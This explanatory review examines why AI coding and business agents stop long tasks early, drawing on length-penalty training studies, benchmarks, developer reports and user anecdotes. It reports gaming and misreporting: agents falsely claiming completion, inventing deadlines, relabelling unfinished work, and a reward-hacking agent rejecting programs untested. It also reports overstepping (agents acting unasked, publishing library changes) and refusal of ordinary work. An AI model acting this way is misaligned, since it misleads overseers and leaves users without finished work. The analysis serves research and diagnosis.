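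The researchers warn that training only on fairly short mathematics problems may hurt performance on tasks with long inputs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on LiveCodeBench and on LongBench v2, which consists of questions about long documents. A control model trained on the same problems without an effective length penalty did slightly better on both benchmarks, as measured by a score that combines accuracy and length. The short training problems may explain only part of the drop, although the differences are small.

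These benchmarks can detect some unfinished work, such as a short program that fails its tests because the model left out an essential function. But they rarely require long, repetitive output, and the science and long-document questions are multiple choice. A model could do well on all of them and still leave out methods when asked to copy a large class, or skip pages when asked to publish 81 of them.

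### Agents trained to take fewer steps

Training agents with a length penalty tests more directly whether a model gives up a search too soon. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find bugs in programs written for competitions. The agent could write and run its own tests over many turns. It then submitted a verdict and, if it suspected a bug, an input designed to make the program fail.

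When the length penalty applied continuously, the median run fell from 10 turns to 7 and from 17,200 tokens to 12,900. The agent found a working counterexample for 59.1% of faulty programs, down from 62.3%. It may have given up some searches too early, but a drop of three percentage points in one comparison run is weak evidence of that. The agent also trained on the same kind of task it was tested on, so the result doesn't show whether the effect of the penalty transfers from one task to another.

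Deng and colleagues responded by restricting the length penalty and alternating training phases with and without it. In the penalized phases, the penalty applied only to unusually long runs with a high reward, and only when at least a quarter of the group had the top reward. Compared with training without length control, this kept responses shorter and avoided a late decline in reward. Limited pressure to be brief therefore seems compatible with persistent work.

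A flaw in scoring reduced the agent's effort much more than the length penalty did. In another run, the reward depended only on the verdict and 85% of the training programs were faulty, so the agent could score well by rejecting programs without testing them. Its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one and its training reward rose, but its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56 and 58%. An agent can therefore learn to skip work without a reward for brevity if it can get the same score either way. Deng and colleagues fixed this by giving most of the reward for a working counterexample.

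Agents can also take fewer turns because their work has improved. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes agents whose code has to pass a formal check. Over training, their runs became shorter, and in three of four experiments they succeeded more often on the first submission. They also almost stopped giving up after a failed submission, which they had done at least 9% of the time early in training. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), coding agents trained with feedback on the opening part of a run also took fewer steps, but they submitted within the first 40 turns about as often in the second half of training (23.9%) as in the first (24.8%).

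Li and colleagues found that training a model to be brief in either single answers or agent work also shortens the other. Training for shorter single answers cut the number of rounds an agent took on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, by 13%. Training an agent to be brief cut its rounds by 52% and its tokens by 67%, and made its single answers up to 44% shorter. These figures measure effort, so they don't show whether the agent finished a repair efficiently or abandoned it.

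Penalties can also discourage an agent from trying, even when trying is still the best strategy. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes agents, not language models, that had to find a hidden path and received a small penalty for each step off it. Their success rate fell to zero because they learned to stay in safe places until time ran out. The same penalty did no such harm in another environment, where agents had nowhere to wait without being penalized. A language agent penalized for every token has nowhere to wait either, but it can often avoid further penalties by ending the run. The comparison is only an analogy, and a reward for finishing the task can outweigh the penalty for continuing.

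Some developers design agent rewards to limit the incentive to stop early. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on a small coding agent, describes a length penalty that applies only to successful runs, and only after they exceed a token allowance.

Cursor, a company that makes coding software, uses a length penalty that gets less steep as a run continues. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

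penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k × (1 − q))

Here x measures effort, and k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1, q is 0.5 and x counts tool calls, another call adds about five times as much to the penalty after 3 calls as after 99. The agent therefore has a stronger incentive to finish easy requests quickly than to cut a long job short near the end. Cursor also penalizes the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Cursor's report doesn't link those unfinished items to the length penalty, but the two penalties give the model separate reasons to be brief and to complete its list.

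## Early stopping in deployed agents and what may cause it

Most of the evidence about early stopping in the commercial models used for long jobs comes from watching them work, because researchers can't train these models with and without a length penalty and compare the results, as they can with small models. Two benchmarks from 2026 and several developers' reports show that commercial agents often stop before a job is finished, even when they have room to continue. The cause is much less clear, because several things besides length penalties could produce this behavior.

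### How unfinished work grows with the job

Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,050 tasks each, set in seven simulated businesses. They measured each task's size by the number of tokens in the tool calls and results that their rule-based program needed to complete it, and grouped the tasks by size, from 64K (up to about 65,000 tokens) to 1M (up to about a million). On average, agents completed 90.4% of a task's parts in the smallest group and 46.8% in the largest. Of the 2,826 runs that failed, 2,558 ended because the agent submitted a final answer, and only 169 because it had used up its tool calls.

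The change is clearest in GPT-5.6 Sol and in Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model. The table gives medians for failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer:

| Model | Task size | Runs measured | Parts completed | Tool calls unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64K | 41 | 66.7% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 256K | 112 | 25.0% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1M | 188 | 1.2% | 96.1% |
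| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64K | 70 | 66.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 256K | 166 | 45.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1M | 183 | 17.1% | 53.9% |

On the largest tasks, a typical failed Gemini run ended after 4% of the permitted tool calls, with almost nothing done. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 855 of its 1,050 tasks and submitted a final answer in 746 of those failures.

These medians exclude successful runs, which were more common on small tasks, so the rows cover different selections of runs. But the trend also appears across all runs of all five models. The share of runs that ended with less than a quarter of the parts done and more than half of the tool calls unused rose from 0.5% in the group with the smallest tasks to 36.3% in the group with the largest.

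In the run that ended after 11 of 81 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol had used about 16 tool calls per page. It had 1,543 calls left for the other 70 pages, or 22 per page. At that pace it would have finished within the allowance, although later pages depend on earlier ones and may need more work. It also stopped before the harness had compacted its context.

Other models kept going on the same kind of work. Grok 4.6, from xAI, completed all 30 of the largest documentation tasks, which include the 81-page job. In one of the largest logistics tasks, it arranged all 256 bookings in 3,571 tool calls, 170 of which returned errors. So a long job or many errors will not make every agent stop.

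On 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 9 times in the benchmark's own harness and 42 times in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. Failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. This comparison is limited evidence about early stopping, because most of the model's failures were probably nearly finished jobs with something missing or wrong. Across all the benchmark's finance tasks, it completed between 86% and 94% of the parts at every task size. Liu and colleagues don't report how Codex affects jobs that GPT-5.6 Sol abandons near the start.

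### When the agent doesn't know what comes next

Patient advocates help people get the care that a clinician has recommended, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and ordering it. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) turned 47 real advocacy cases into simulations and ran 14 models three times on each. The agent could take up to 150 actions and had to work out for itself whom to contact and what they needed.

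Of the 1,974 runs, 1,053 didn't reach every required outcome. In 744 of these, or 71%, the agent called the finish tool before finishing the required work. Only 219 runs reached the action limit. In 97% of the early finishes, the agent had already performed at least one operation, such as placing an order or submitting a form.

Some of the 744 early finishes may not be early stops as defined here. The agents couldn't see the list of required outcomes, so some may have believed that they had finished, and others may not have known how to continue. Mistaken belief doesn't seem to explain most of the early finishes. Reviewers found that 717 of the agents' closing summaries clearly claimed the case was complete, and 233 of those came from incomplete runs. Even if all 233 came from runs that finished early, the agent didn't clearly claim to be done in about 500 of the 744. Many summaries listed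 both completed and open work, which may sometimes be a reasonable way to hand over a case that is waiting on somebody else.

To find out what held the agents back, Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route, a series of steps known to lead to every required outcome. Without it, Gemini 3.7 Flash had left 87 of 141 runs incomplete and had never reached the action limit. It passed 29.8% of runs without the route and 91.5% with it, which leaves at most 12 runs that could have ended early. Muse Spark 1.2, from Meta, went from 44.0% to 97.2%. (To pass, an agent also needed permission and evidence for its actions.)

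These models usually did the work when they had the steps, so a general tendency to cut long work short probably doesn't explain most of their early finishes. But the steps may have helped in more than one way. With them, the agent didn't have to search for what to do next, and it also had a checklist of what was left.

Removing delays, deadlines and misleading contacts also made the cases easier, but it didn't have this effect. The share of runs that reached every outcome rose by 2.1 percentage points for Muse Spark and fell by 7.8 for Gemini. Waiting and setbacks therefore don't seem to be the main reason that agents finished early.

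Not knowing how to proceed is a weaker explanation for why GPT-5.6 Sol stopped early in the 81-page run. The task brief named every page, the harness supplied written procedures, and the model had already used those procedures to complete 11 pages.

### Wrapping up with room left

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes early stopping that depends on the model's estimate of its remaining context. When Cognition switched its coding agent, Devin, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found that the model summarized its progress and hurried to finish as it approached its context limit. The model also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of room but wrongly estimated that it was near the limit. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety", a term that doesn't imply the model feels anxious.

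According to Cognition, the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave very precise figures for these wrong estimates. An agent whose estimates are always too low will wrap up too soon but won't run out of room. If its estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, it would make both mistakes about equally often.

Cognition first tried a reminder at the start of the prompt. That wasn't enough, so it added another at the end. It then switched on a context window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000, and the model behaved normally, without the shortcuts. After 180,000 tokens, an agent with a 200,000-token window has 20,000 left. With the larger window, it appears to have 820,000 left, even though Cognition will stop it at the same point.

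This remedy is close to an experiment on the cause, because it changed how much context the model appeared to have without changing how much it could use. However, Cognition didn't publish counts of unfinished tasks before and after the change, and the version with the larger window may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic saw the same behavior when it built a harness for programming jobs that take hours. Compaction alone wasn't enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 working, so Anthropic had to use context resets, in which a new agent starts with an empty context window and a written handover from the previous agent. Resets make the harness more complicated, use extra tokens and slow each run down.

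Compaction also frees up room in the context window, so its failure to prevent early stopping needs an explanation. The model may wrap up before compaction begins, or the summary of a long session may make it more likely to act as if the end were near. Anthropic says only that compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate.

Anthropic could drop the resets with Claude Opus 4.5 because the model had largely lost the behavior. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further and describes the behavior as gone. But some users report that Opus 4.5 often stopped on large tasks just before its context window filled up. Both accounts may be accurate, since Anthropic's harness had the agent build one feature at a time, while these users saw early stops mostly on large tasks that they hadn't divided up. Neither side has published counts of early stops.

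### The argument that length penalties are the cause

Some users of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suspect that length penalties cause these early stops. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers reward models for using fewer tokens, less time or less money.
2. On long tasks, this reward pays for stopping sooner than users want.
3. The tendency carries over from training to users' tasks.
4. There it outweighs instructions to continue.

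Some developers penalize length in training. Moonshot AI and Cursor have published rewards that include a length penalty, and Naver has described training with length targets. Much less information is available about the commercial models that stopped early in these reports. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026) describes the sources of the training data and the values that later training was meant to instill, but its section on the training process doesn't describe the rewards.

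One company's use of a length penalty isn't evidence that another company uses one. Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to persist until the end of a task, so a Claude model may have been trained both to keep working and to be brief. To settle whether a length penalty made a model stop early, its developer would have to disclose whether the reward includes length, whether the penalty also applies to failed runs, and how long the training tasks were. A general statement that training encourages efficiency wouldn't be enough, because rewards that encourage efficiency can treat an unfinished task very differently.

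**The reward favors stopping too soon.** This can happen even if the penalty suits the training tasks. Suppose an agent is improving a program. The first block of 10,000 tokens adds 0.08 to its score, and each further block adds half as much as the one before. If the length penalty subtracts 0.015 per block, training favors stopping after three blocks. If the scorer detects only half of each improvement, training favors stopping after two. A user who thinks another block is worthwhile for any gain above 0.001 would want seven. On long tasks, the penalty is certain while the benefit of further work is often small or hard to measure, so training can favor stopping much earlier than the user wants.

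However, if a scorer gives nothing for incomplete work, most early stops won't increase the reward. Under a reward such as Arora and Zanette's, every correct answer scores above zero, so a run that earns zero for finishing 11 of 81 pages can't outscore a complete one by saving tokens. Training can still reinforce early stopping when the agent would almost certainly fail anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 1.9% of the largest tasks in SkillHorizon. If each attempt at a training task had that chance, all 16 rollouts in a group would fail about 74% of the time, and a length penalty that also covers failures would then reinforce the shortest one. This happens only if developers train on tasks that the model nearly always fails, penalize failed runs for length, and keep groups in which every rollout failed. Some published methods avoid the last two conditions.

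Brevity learned in mathematics carries over to other subjects, and it also spreads between single answers and agent work. Most of those experiments measured effort, however, and the clearest case of missing work came from a small model close to a training collapse. The behavior of deployed agents only partly fits the idea that they learned brevity in training. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 583,490 tool calls across the benchmark, about half as many as Grok 4.6, which is what a habit of brevity would produce. GPT-5.6 Sol made 1,134,881, nearly as many as Grok, and its median run used 82% of the permitted calls, the highest share of the five models, yet it completed the least work. A general habit of using fewer steps doesn't describe that model well, though it may have learned to stop in particular situations.

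**The tendency to stop early outweighs instructions.** Users report that Opus models given a precise stopping condition have checked it, found that it wasn't met and stopped anyway. Cognition's trouble with reminders is also consistent with a trained tendency that competes with the prompt. In SkillHorizon, by contrast, the instructions allowed agents to end an incomplete task, so stopping early didn't violate them.

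Training can also lead a model to reason when instructions tell it not to. When users tell Opus 4.6 to answer a hard mathematics problem immediately, without reasoning, it often reasons anyway, though it obeys on easy problems. A plausible explanation is that training rewarded a correct answer in the wrong format more than a wrong answer in the right format. Training rewards could likewise lead an agent to stop early despite instructions to continue. The main objection is that instructions do work to some extent. Cognition's second reminder helped, and users say they can mostly avoid the problem by changing their instructions and harness. An agent could also ignore an instruction because it handles long contexts badly, even if training gave it no tendency to stop early.

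### Other ways to produce the same behavior

Each premise is plausible, but the argument also has to compete with other causes that need no length penalty at all.

Some causes of early stopping come from how training runs ended. An agent may have learned to hand in its work before the context window fills, and may still do so where compaction would let it continue. Developers also train models not to repeat the same steps endlessly, which could make a model abandon any work that resembles a loop, such as applying the same procedure to 81 pages. And if the scorer checked only part of each task, leaving out the rest did not lower the model's score. Some practitioners say such partial checks are common in training environments, but there is no published count.

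Early stopping may also come from the human text that models learn from before reinforcement learning. Articles and stories usually end soon after a result or resolution, and few documents repeat a procedure 81 times. A model that has just reported success on the eleventh page may write an ending because endings often follow such passages.

Early stops could also come from ordinary mistakes. An agent that wrongly decides to continue can still stop at the next step, but it gets no next step after wrongly deciding it is done. Even if both mistakes were equally common, users would mainly notice the early stops. When several agents share a project, one agent's mistake can spread to the others. Users describe an agent that finished its own part and wrote in a shared document that the whole project was complete. Later agents tended to accept this, even when they found evidence that work remained.

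Finally, the conditions of a particular run can make an agent stop early. According to Anthropic, models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the context window fills, so an agent may lose track of the remaining work. The system prompt may also include an instruction to be brief, or the agent may fail to work out what to do next, as in the advocacy cases.

These causes make different predictions:

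| Possible cause | When early stops should be most common | What should prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalties | On long tasks where further progress is small or hard to score | Training without the penalty |
| Training runs that ended at the context limit | Near what the model takes to be its limit | A window that appears larger |
| Training against loops | After repetition or a period without progress | More varied steps |
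| Scorers that checked only part of the task | Before parts that are hard to check | Training with complete scoring |
| Endings in human text | After a milestone or a summary | Fewer summaries during the run |
| One mistaken "done" | At a steady rate per step | A second check before the run ends |
| Loss of coherence in long contexts | As the context fills up | A fresh context |
| Instructions to be brief | In harnesses that contain them | Removing the instructions |
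| Not knowing the next step | Where the agent has to find the route | Supplying the route |

### Observations that separate the causes

Much of the evidence fits nearly every row of this table. Longer jobs give the agent more chances to make a mistake, fill more of the context, contain more repetition and incur a larger length penalty, so we can't identify the cause from an increase in unfinished work on longer jobs. We also can't identify it from an unused allowance or a summary that wrongly claims success.

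A more informative measure is how steeply completion falls as tasks get larger. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 29 of the 30 smallest field-maintenance tasks in SkillHorizon, which needed about 170 business operations each. The largest needed about 3,800. If the agent had the same small chance of going wrong at every operation, it should have completed about 47% of the large tasks and, if repairs are spread evenly through a task, about 70% of the repairs. It completed none of the 30 large tasks and 4.6% of the repairs. With only 30 small tasks, its true success rate on them could be as low as 83%, but even at that rate it should have completed about a quarter of the repairs in the large tasks.

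A steady rate of mistaken stops therefore doesn't explain Gemini's results, and neither does a full context. If Gemini's tool calls and results were about as long as the rule-based program's, a typical failed run among the largest tasks had produced at most about 60,000 tokens of them when it ended, and the harness compacts only at 200,000. Something about a large job seems to affect the agent long before it has done much of the work. The brief sets out the job near the start, so a model could behave this way if it had learned to avoid long plans or if it wrongly expected the job not to fit in its context window.

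The harness's request for confirmation also helps test whether the agent said "done" by mistake. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of wrongly submitting a final answer at each step. Over 1,000 steps, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once. If it has to submit twice in a row and the two mistakes are independent, that chance falls to about 0.1%. In the 81-page run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted again immediately, so a momentary slip probably doesn't explain the early stop. But the same misunderstanding could have caused both submissions, because the agent looked at nothing new between them.

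What Sonnet 4.5 had learned about context limits explains its early stopping better than a simple length penalty does. The best evidence is that the behavior changed when Cognition made the context window appear larger. A general habit of brevity shouldn't have depended much on the apparent window size. Loss of coherence isn't a good explanation either, because the agent could use the same number of tokens as before. The model also wrote longer summaries when its context window was shorter, and sometimes spent more tokens on them than on solving the problem. A length penalty would discourage that, whereas training that rewarded a handover before the window filled would encourage it.

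The same explanation is harder to apply to the models in SkillHorizon, which often stopped far from any limit. It would need an extra assumption, such as that training with much shorter context windows still affects the models' estimates. Users have suggested this for Opus 4.6, which they have seen stop well before compaction was due, but no experiment has tested it.

Agents may abandon failing work for several reasons. When a part of a task failed a check, SkillHorizon's agents could usually correct it and try again. Liu and colleagues counted the failed parts that still hadn't passed within seven further checks. The share that agents stopped checking before the seventh rose from 10.4% of failed parts on the smallest tasks to 24.7% on the largest, while only about 2% failed all seven checks in either group. Training against loops would make an agent abandon a failing part, but so would a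 length penalty or a muddled context. To separate these causes, researchers could keep the number of tokens constant and vary only how repetitive the work is.

Agents can't be stopping early only because they were asked to be brief. They stopped early in both benchmarks, although Liu and colleagues' published instructions don't ask for brevity and Vasudevan and colleagues ran every model at a high or maximum reasoning setting. When Vasudevan and colleagues cut Muse Spark's reasoning to a minimum, the share of runs that reached every outcome fell from 52.5% to 44.0%. The setting matters, but even at the higher setting, 47.5% of the model's runs missed at least one outcome.

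Weaker performance in long contexts probably contributes to some unfinished work. In SkillHorizon, agents passed the first check on a part 84.5% of the time when the earlier results they needed were still in the context, and 77.2% of the time when compaction had removed them. Yet many of the least complete runs ended while the agent still had its original context. Runs without compaction completed 37.0% of their parts on average, compared with 71.3% for runs with at least one compaction. This difference doesn't show that compaction helps, because an agent that stops early enough never reaches it.

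Scoring and human text are the least tested of these causes. Researchers could test scoring by training agents with scorers that check different parts of the same task, then seeing whether the agents skip the unchecked parts. They could test human text by looking for the same early endings in a model before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's experience is a reason to take scoring seriously. In early versions of its harness, a Claude agent that reviewed other agents' work found real problems, decided that they didn't matter much and approved the work. If developers use a model like that to score training runs, unfinished work can earn a full reward.

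### Agents that carry on unasked

Users also report the opposite fault, in which agents do more than they were asked to do. One user asked Opus 4.6 for a script and mentioned that he would run it on another machine, but the agent prepared to launch it itself. Another agent using the same model asked whether to repeat an analysis. The user said goodbye because he was busy, and the agent took this as permission and went ahead. A third agent found that a software library lacked a feature, so it copied the library, changed it and published the change to the main version without asking.

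These are anecdotes, and in the first two cases the instructions were open to interpretation. The second agent also worked in a system that kept a session open until the user clearly ended it. But Anthropic reports that the more recent Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, so the problem isn't limited to a few users' experiences.

If early stops and unrequested actions came from random errors about when to stop, users should also see agents check finished work again and again. Users who report early stops say they rarely see this. The agents in the three anecdotes did work that nobody had approved, which is different from doing the assigned work too thoroughly.

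One suggested explanation for why agents act without asking is that early agents gave up too easily, so developers trained later ones to keep acting. Pressure to save effort may also contribute to both this fault and early stopping. An agent that asks a question uses an extra turn and may have to wait, while one that guesses can finish sooner. A model trained to reach a scored result in few steps could therefore learn to skip both the last part of a long job and the question it should have asked before starting. Researchers could test this by training agents with and without a length penalty and counting unfinished parts and unapproved actions in the same runs.

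## The reasons models give for stopping

Agents that stop early often give a reason, such as a lack of space, a lack of time or the late hour. A developer who believes it may pay for a larger context window or remove a deadline, which helps only if the stated reason is why the agent stopped.

### Five cases

A model's stated reason for stopping implies both that something is true of the run and that this led the model to stop. Either can be false while the other is true. In the table, "operator" means whoever runs the model, and "belief" means only that the model's actions are consistent with a mistake.

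| Case | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True report | The reason is accurate and affected the stop | A model with a reasoning budget of zero writes that the budget is zero and answers at once |
| False belief | The model acts on a mistake about its situation | An agent takes a workload of millions of items to be 49 |
| Invented reason | The reason is false or played no part in the stop, and no such mistake explains it | An agent cites a deadline that doesn't exist |
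| Inserted reason | The operator's software writes the reason into the output | Software ends the reasoning with a sentence about the user's limited time |
| Silent stop | The model gives no reason | An agent skips part of a task without comment |

vLLM's *Seed OSS 36B*, a guide to running an open model from ByteDance, gives an example of a model correctly reporting why it stops reasoning. When the reasoning budget is set to zero, the model writes that the budget is 0 and that it will therefore start answering directly. The statement matches the setting, and a user can test the setting's effect by raising the budget.

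The agent that mistook millions of items for 49 ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model. According to *Agent in a Bottle*, it submitted 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with long contexts, describes a similar mistake by an agent that had to search a product catalog. It fetched only the first 100 products, found no match and stopped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how much room it had left and acted on those estimates, so they also count as false beliefs.

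In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When an AI reviewer told one agent that part of its task was undone, the agent cited time constraints that did not exist. In the default setup of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model typically left things out without giving a reason. When Opus 4.5 finished just before its context ran out, it never explained that it had hurried.

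### Sentences written by the operator

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers can limit the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. When the reasoning reaches a length set by the user, the software stops it and inserts a first-person sentence that begins "Considering the limited time by the user" and goes on to say that the answer must come now. The model then answers from the reasoning it has done so far.

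When a model cuts its reasoning short and says the user is in a hurry, that may not be true. Someone who reads the transcript later will still find what looks like the model's own excuse for stopping.

Alibaba's team writes that it didn't explicitly train the models to answer after this interruption. The ability to answer from partial reasoning emerged from training on a mix of examples, some with full reasoning and others with an empty reasoning section. The inserted sentence therefore isn't evidence that Qwen3 learned to cite a lack of time. A later model could pick up the habit if its training data included such transcripts, but that is conjecture.

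Other operators use shorter sentences. *REChart* (2026), a study of models that edit charts, interrupted the reasoning with a prompt that begins "Time is up." Wording like this could affect the answer as well as the transcript. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which tests how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", controls for this. The researchers capped the reasoning at between 64 and 2,048 tokens and added Qwen3's sentence. In another version, they added only the marker that closes the reasoning, to separate the effect of less reasoning from that of apparent time pressure.

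Operators have a reason to cut reasoning off instead of just asking for less of it, because its length can depend more on the problem than on the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on grade-school mathematics problems when asked to use 256, and 735 when asked to use 1,024.

ByteDance's Seed-OSS works differently, because the model itself writes sentences about its budget. The model card, ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025), gives an example with a budget of 512 tokens. While reasoning, the model writes that it has used 129 tokens and has 383 left, then 258 with 254 left, then 393 with 119 left. Finally it writes that it has used up the budget and will start answering. ByteDance recommends budgets in multiples of 512 because it trained the model extensively on those values, so this model's training did cover stopping at a stated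 budget.

An operator can check each of these sentences about the budget with a token counter. If the model reported 119 tokens left and then wrote 20 tokens later that its budget was exhausted, the second statement would be false. Even an accurate sentence may not cause the model to stop reasoning, since the budget is also in its prompt.

Models can also describe a token budget as a time limit. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to keep its reasoning within budgets of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, but it didn't. They found only one example in which the reasoning mentioned the budget. In that example, the model wrote of "time constraints (trying to keep within 16000 tokens)" and considered another approach. Without the words in parentheses, a reader would have thought the model had made up the time limit, even though the prompt did contain a limit.

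### Excuses from coding agents

Greenblatt ran his agents for long periods on large tasks that are hard to check, conditions he says make these problems more common. He gave them a checklist to complete before stopping and had another model review the result. When the reviewer found something missing, the agents often wrote that they had left it for future work or documented it as a limitation, and this frequently satisfied the reviewer. The agents were much more responsive when a human user hinted that something still needed doing.

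A model can also excuse unfinished work by calling it a design decision. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between tasks while it waits. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, although the plan had been to replace them.

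Greenblatt then changed the harness so that an agent could stop only after writing a set sentence saying it had completed the task and the whole checklist. Agents sometimes wrote this sentence when it was false. Because they could not stop without it, the sentence was a way to end the run as much as a report on the work.

The Opus agents that stopped despite finding their stopping condition unmet also gave excuses that made little sense. They can't have stopped because they believed the condition was met, since they had just found that it wasn't. They could still have been wrong about something else, such as whether further work would achieve anything. Greenblatt cautions that it is hard to tell whether a model believes its excuses.

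In O'Reilly's *My AI kept pushing me to ship so I asked it why*, a developer describes an assistant that kept proposing to postpone work to a later release. He had it search about six weeks of chats for proposals that went against his standing instructions. It found more than a dozen, and five of them directly contradicted a rule in the same conversation against deferring work. The assistant compiled the list itself, so the count is only a rough guide.

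TechRadar's *Coding AI tells developer to write it himself* (2025) reported an earlier case with a more unusual reason. The assistant in Cursor's code editor stopped after writing about 750 to 800 lines in an hour and told the developer that he should learn to write the code himself, though he hadn't asked to learn.

### A count of stopping phrases

In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, published on GitHub an analysis of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, the analysis's main finding about stopping was that the agent went from never triggering a check on its final messages to triggering it about ten times a day. Ben Vanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, gives the same figures in more detail and includes the program that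 ran the check.

The program is a stop hook, which runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. It searches the last message for certain phrases and, if it finds one, orders the agent to continue. It did this 173 times between March 8 and 25:

| Category | Catches | Example phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility for a fault | 73 | "existing issue" |
| Asking for permission to continue | 40 | "should I continue?" |
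| Declaring a stopping point | 18 | "good stopping point" |
| Calling a fault a known limitation | 14 | "future work" |
| Citing the length of the session | 4 | "getting long" |
| Not categorized | 24 | |

Only 4 of the 173 catches, about 2%, cited the length of the session. The true share may be higher because the published program records only the first matching phrase and checks for denials of responsibility first. A message that both denied responsibility and cited the session's length would therefore count only as a denial. The published daily figures add up to 176 catches, not 173.

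These are counts of phrases, so they don't show how many reasons were false. For example, an agent that mentions an existing bug may be right about it. The counts also miss agents that stop silently, because those don't trigger the hook.

The hook recorded nothing before March 8, but this is weaker evidence of a sudden change than it seems. The programmers added each phrase to the hook after an incident, so they designed it to catch what happened in March. They were also running far more agents by then. Vanik's figures show 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March. March had one catch for every 690 requests, and at that rate February would have had about two. The February request count may be too low, however, because the same table lists 5,608 user prompts for that month.

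Claude wrote the report from its own session logs, so the report is an example of a model explaining its behavior. Claude attributed the decline to shallower reasoning, and linked the decline to a change that removed the reasoning from the saved transcripts. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that this change only hid the reasoning from users. He suggested that Claude may not have detected the reasoning because it was missing from the transcripts. But he confirmed that Anthropic had made two changes to how much the model reasoned. From February 9, Opus 4.6 set its own reasoning length, and in early March Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium.

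A fuller answer followed later in April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in its products:

| Change | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 |
| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 |
| An instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needs more | April 16 | April 20 |

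Only the lower effort setting was in place while the hook recorded its 173 catches. That setting may have contributed to them, but Anthropic doesn't discuss the hook or early stopping. If the setting did contribute, it was one cause of the catches, and none of the listed phrases mention it.

In the post, Anthropic also writes that Opus 4.7 tends to be verbose and that the company used training, prompting and product changes to reduce this. Anthropic doesn't describe the training or say whether it penalized length, so the post supports only the first step of the causal chain, that developers train models to be brief.

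### Tiredness and the late hour

Reports of models citing the late hour are mostly anecdotes from May 2026, and they usually concern the user's need for sleep. PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) reports one user's complaint that Claude tried to end a late-night coding session because "it's late" and the work would be better after sleep. A post on a software company's forum, *Claude suddenly telling me to go to bed* (2026), describes Claude saying "Now phone down. Sleep. Tomorrow we cook." as it broke off work on a script at 10 in the morning.

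In *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found that hundreds of Reddit users had reported these messages over several months, and that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand the cause. The reports don't show how often the messages occur. They also don't show how often work was left undone, since a model can suggest sleep after finishing a task.

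First-hand, dated accounts of a model citing its own tiredness are harder to find. In one secondhand account, a user was setting up automated systems for clients when Claude said it needed to rest. A language model does not get physically tired, but its performance can decline as its context fills up. A model's claim of fatigue could therefore coincide with a real decline, but none of these accounts provides evidence that it did.

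### How an invented reason could arise

Training can teach a model when to stop without teaching it to explain the stop correctly. Take the basic length penalty from earlier, under which an answer that the scorer accepts earns 1 minus 0.0001 per token. Suppose the scorer overlooks missing work, and the model makes four attempts at a task:

| Rollout | Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
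| Completes the task | 4,000 | 0.600 | −0.149 |
| Stops halfway without comment | 2,000 | 0.800 | +0.051 |
| Stops halfway and cites a nonexistent deadline | 2,020 | 0.798 | +0.049 |
| Stops halfway and admits skipping the rest | 2,020 | 0.798 | +0.049 |

Stopping halfway earns a much higher reward, but the reward is the same whether the model gives a false reason or an honest one. Training reinforces every token of both rollouts, including the false sentence. Stopping without giving a reason earns slightly more because the output is shorter, so a length penalty alone gives a model a small incentive to give no reason. That fits Greenblatt's observation that Opus usually gave none, although many other things could explain it.

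In human writing, authors omit details for lack of space, leave questions for future work and stop because it is late. These reasons are often true for them. A model could learn from such writing that these phrases go with unfinished work, and then use them when they don't apply to its own situation. Similarly, a model that doesn't know the time could tell a user to sleep at 10 in the morning because the conversation resembles one that people have at night.

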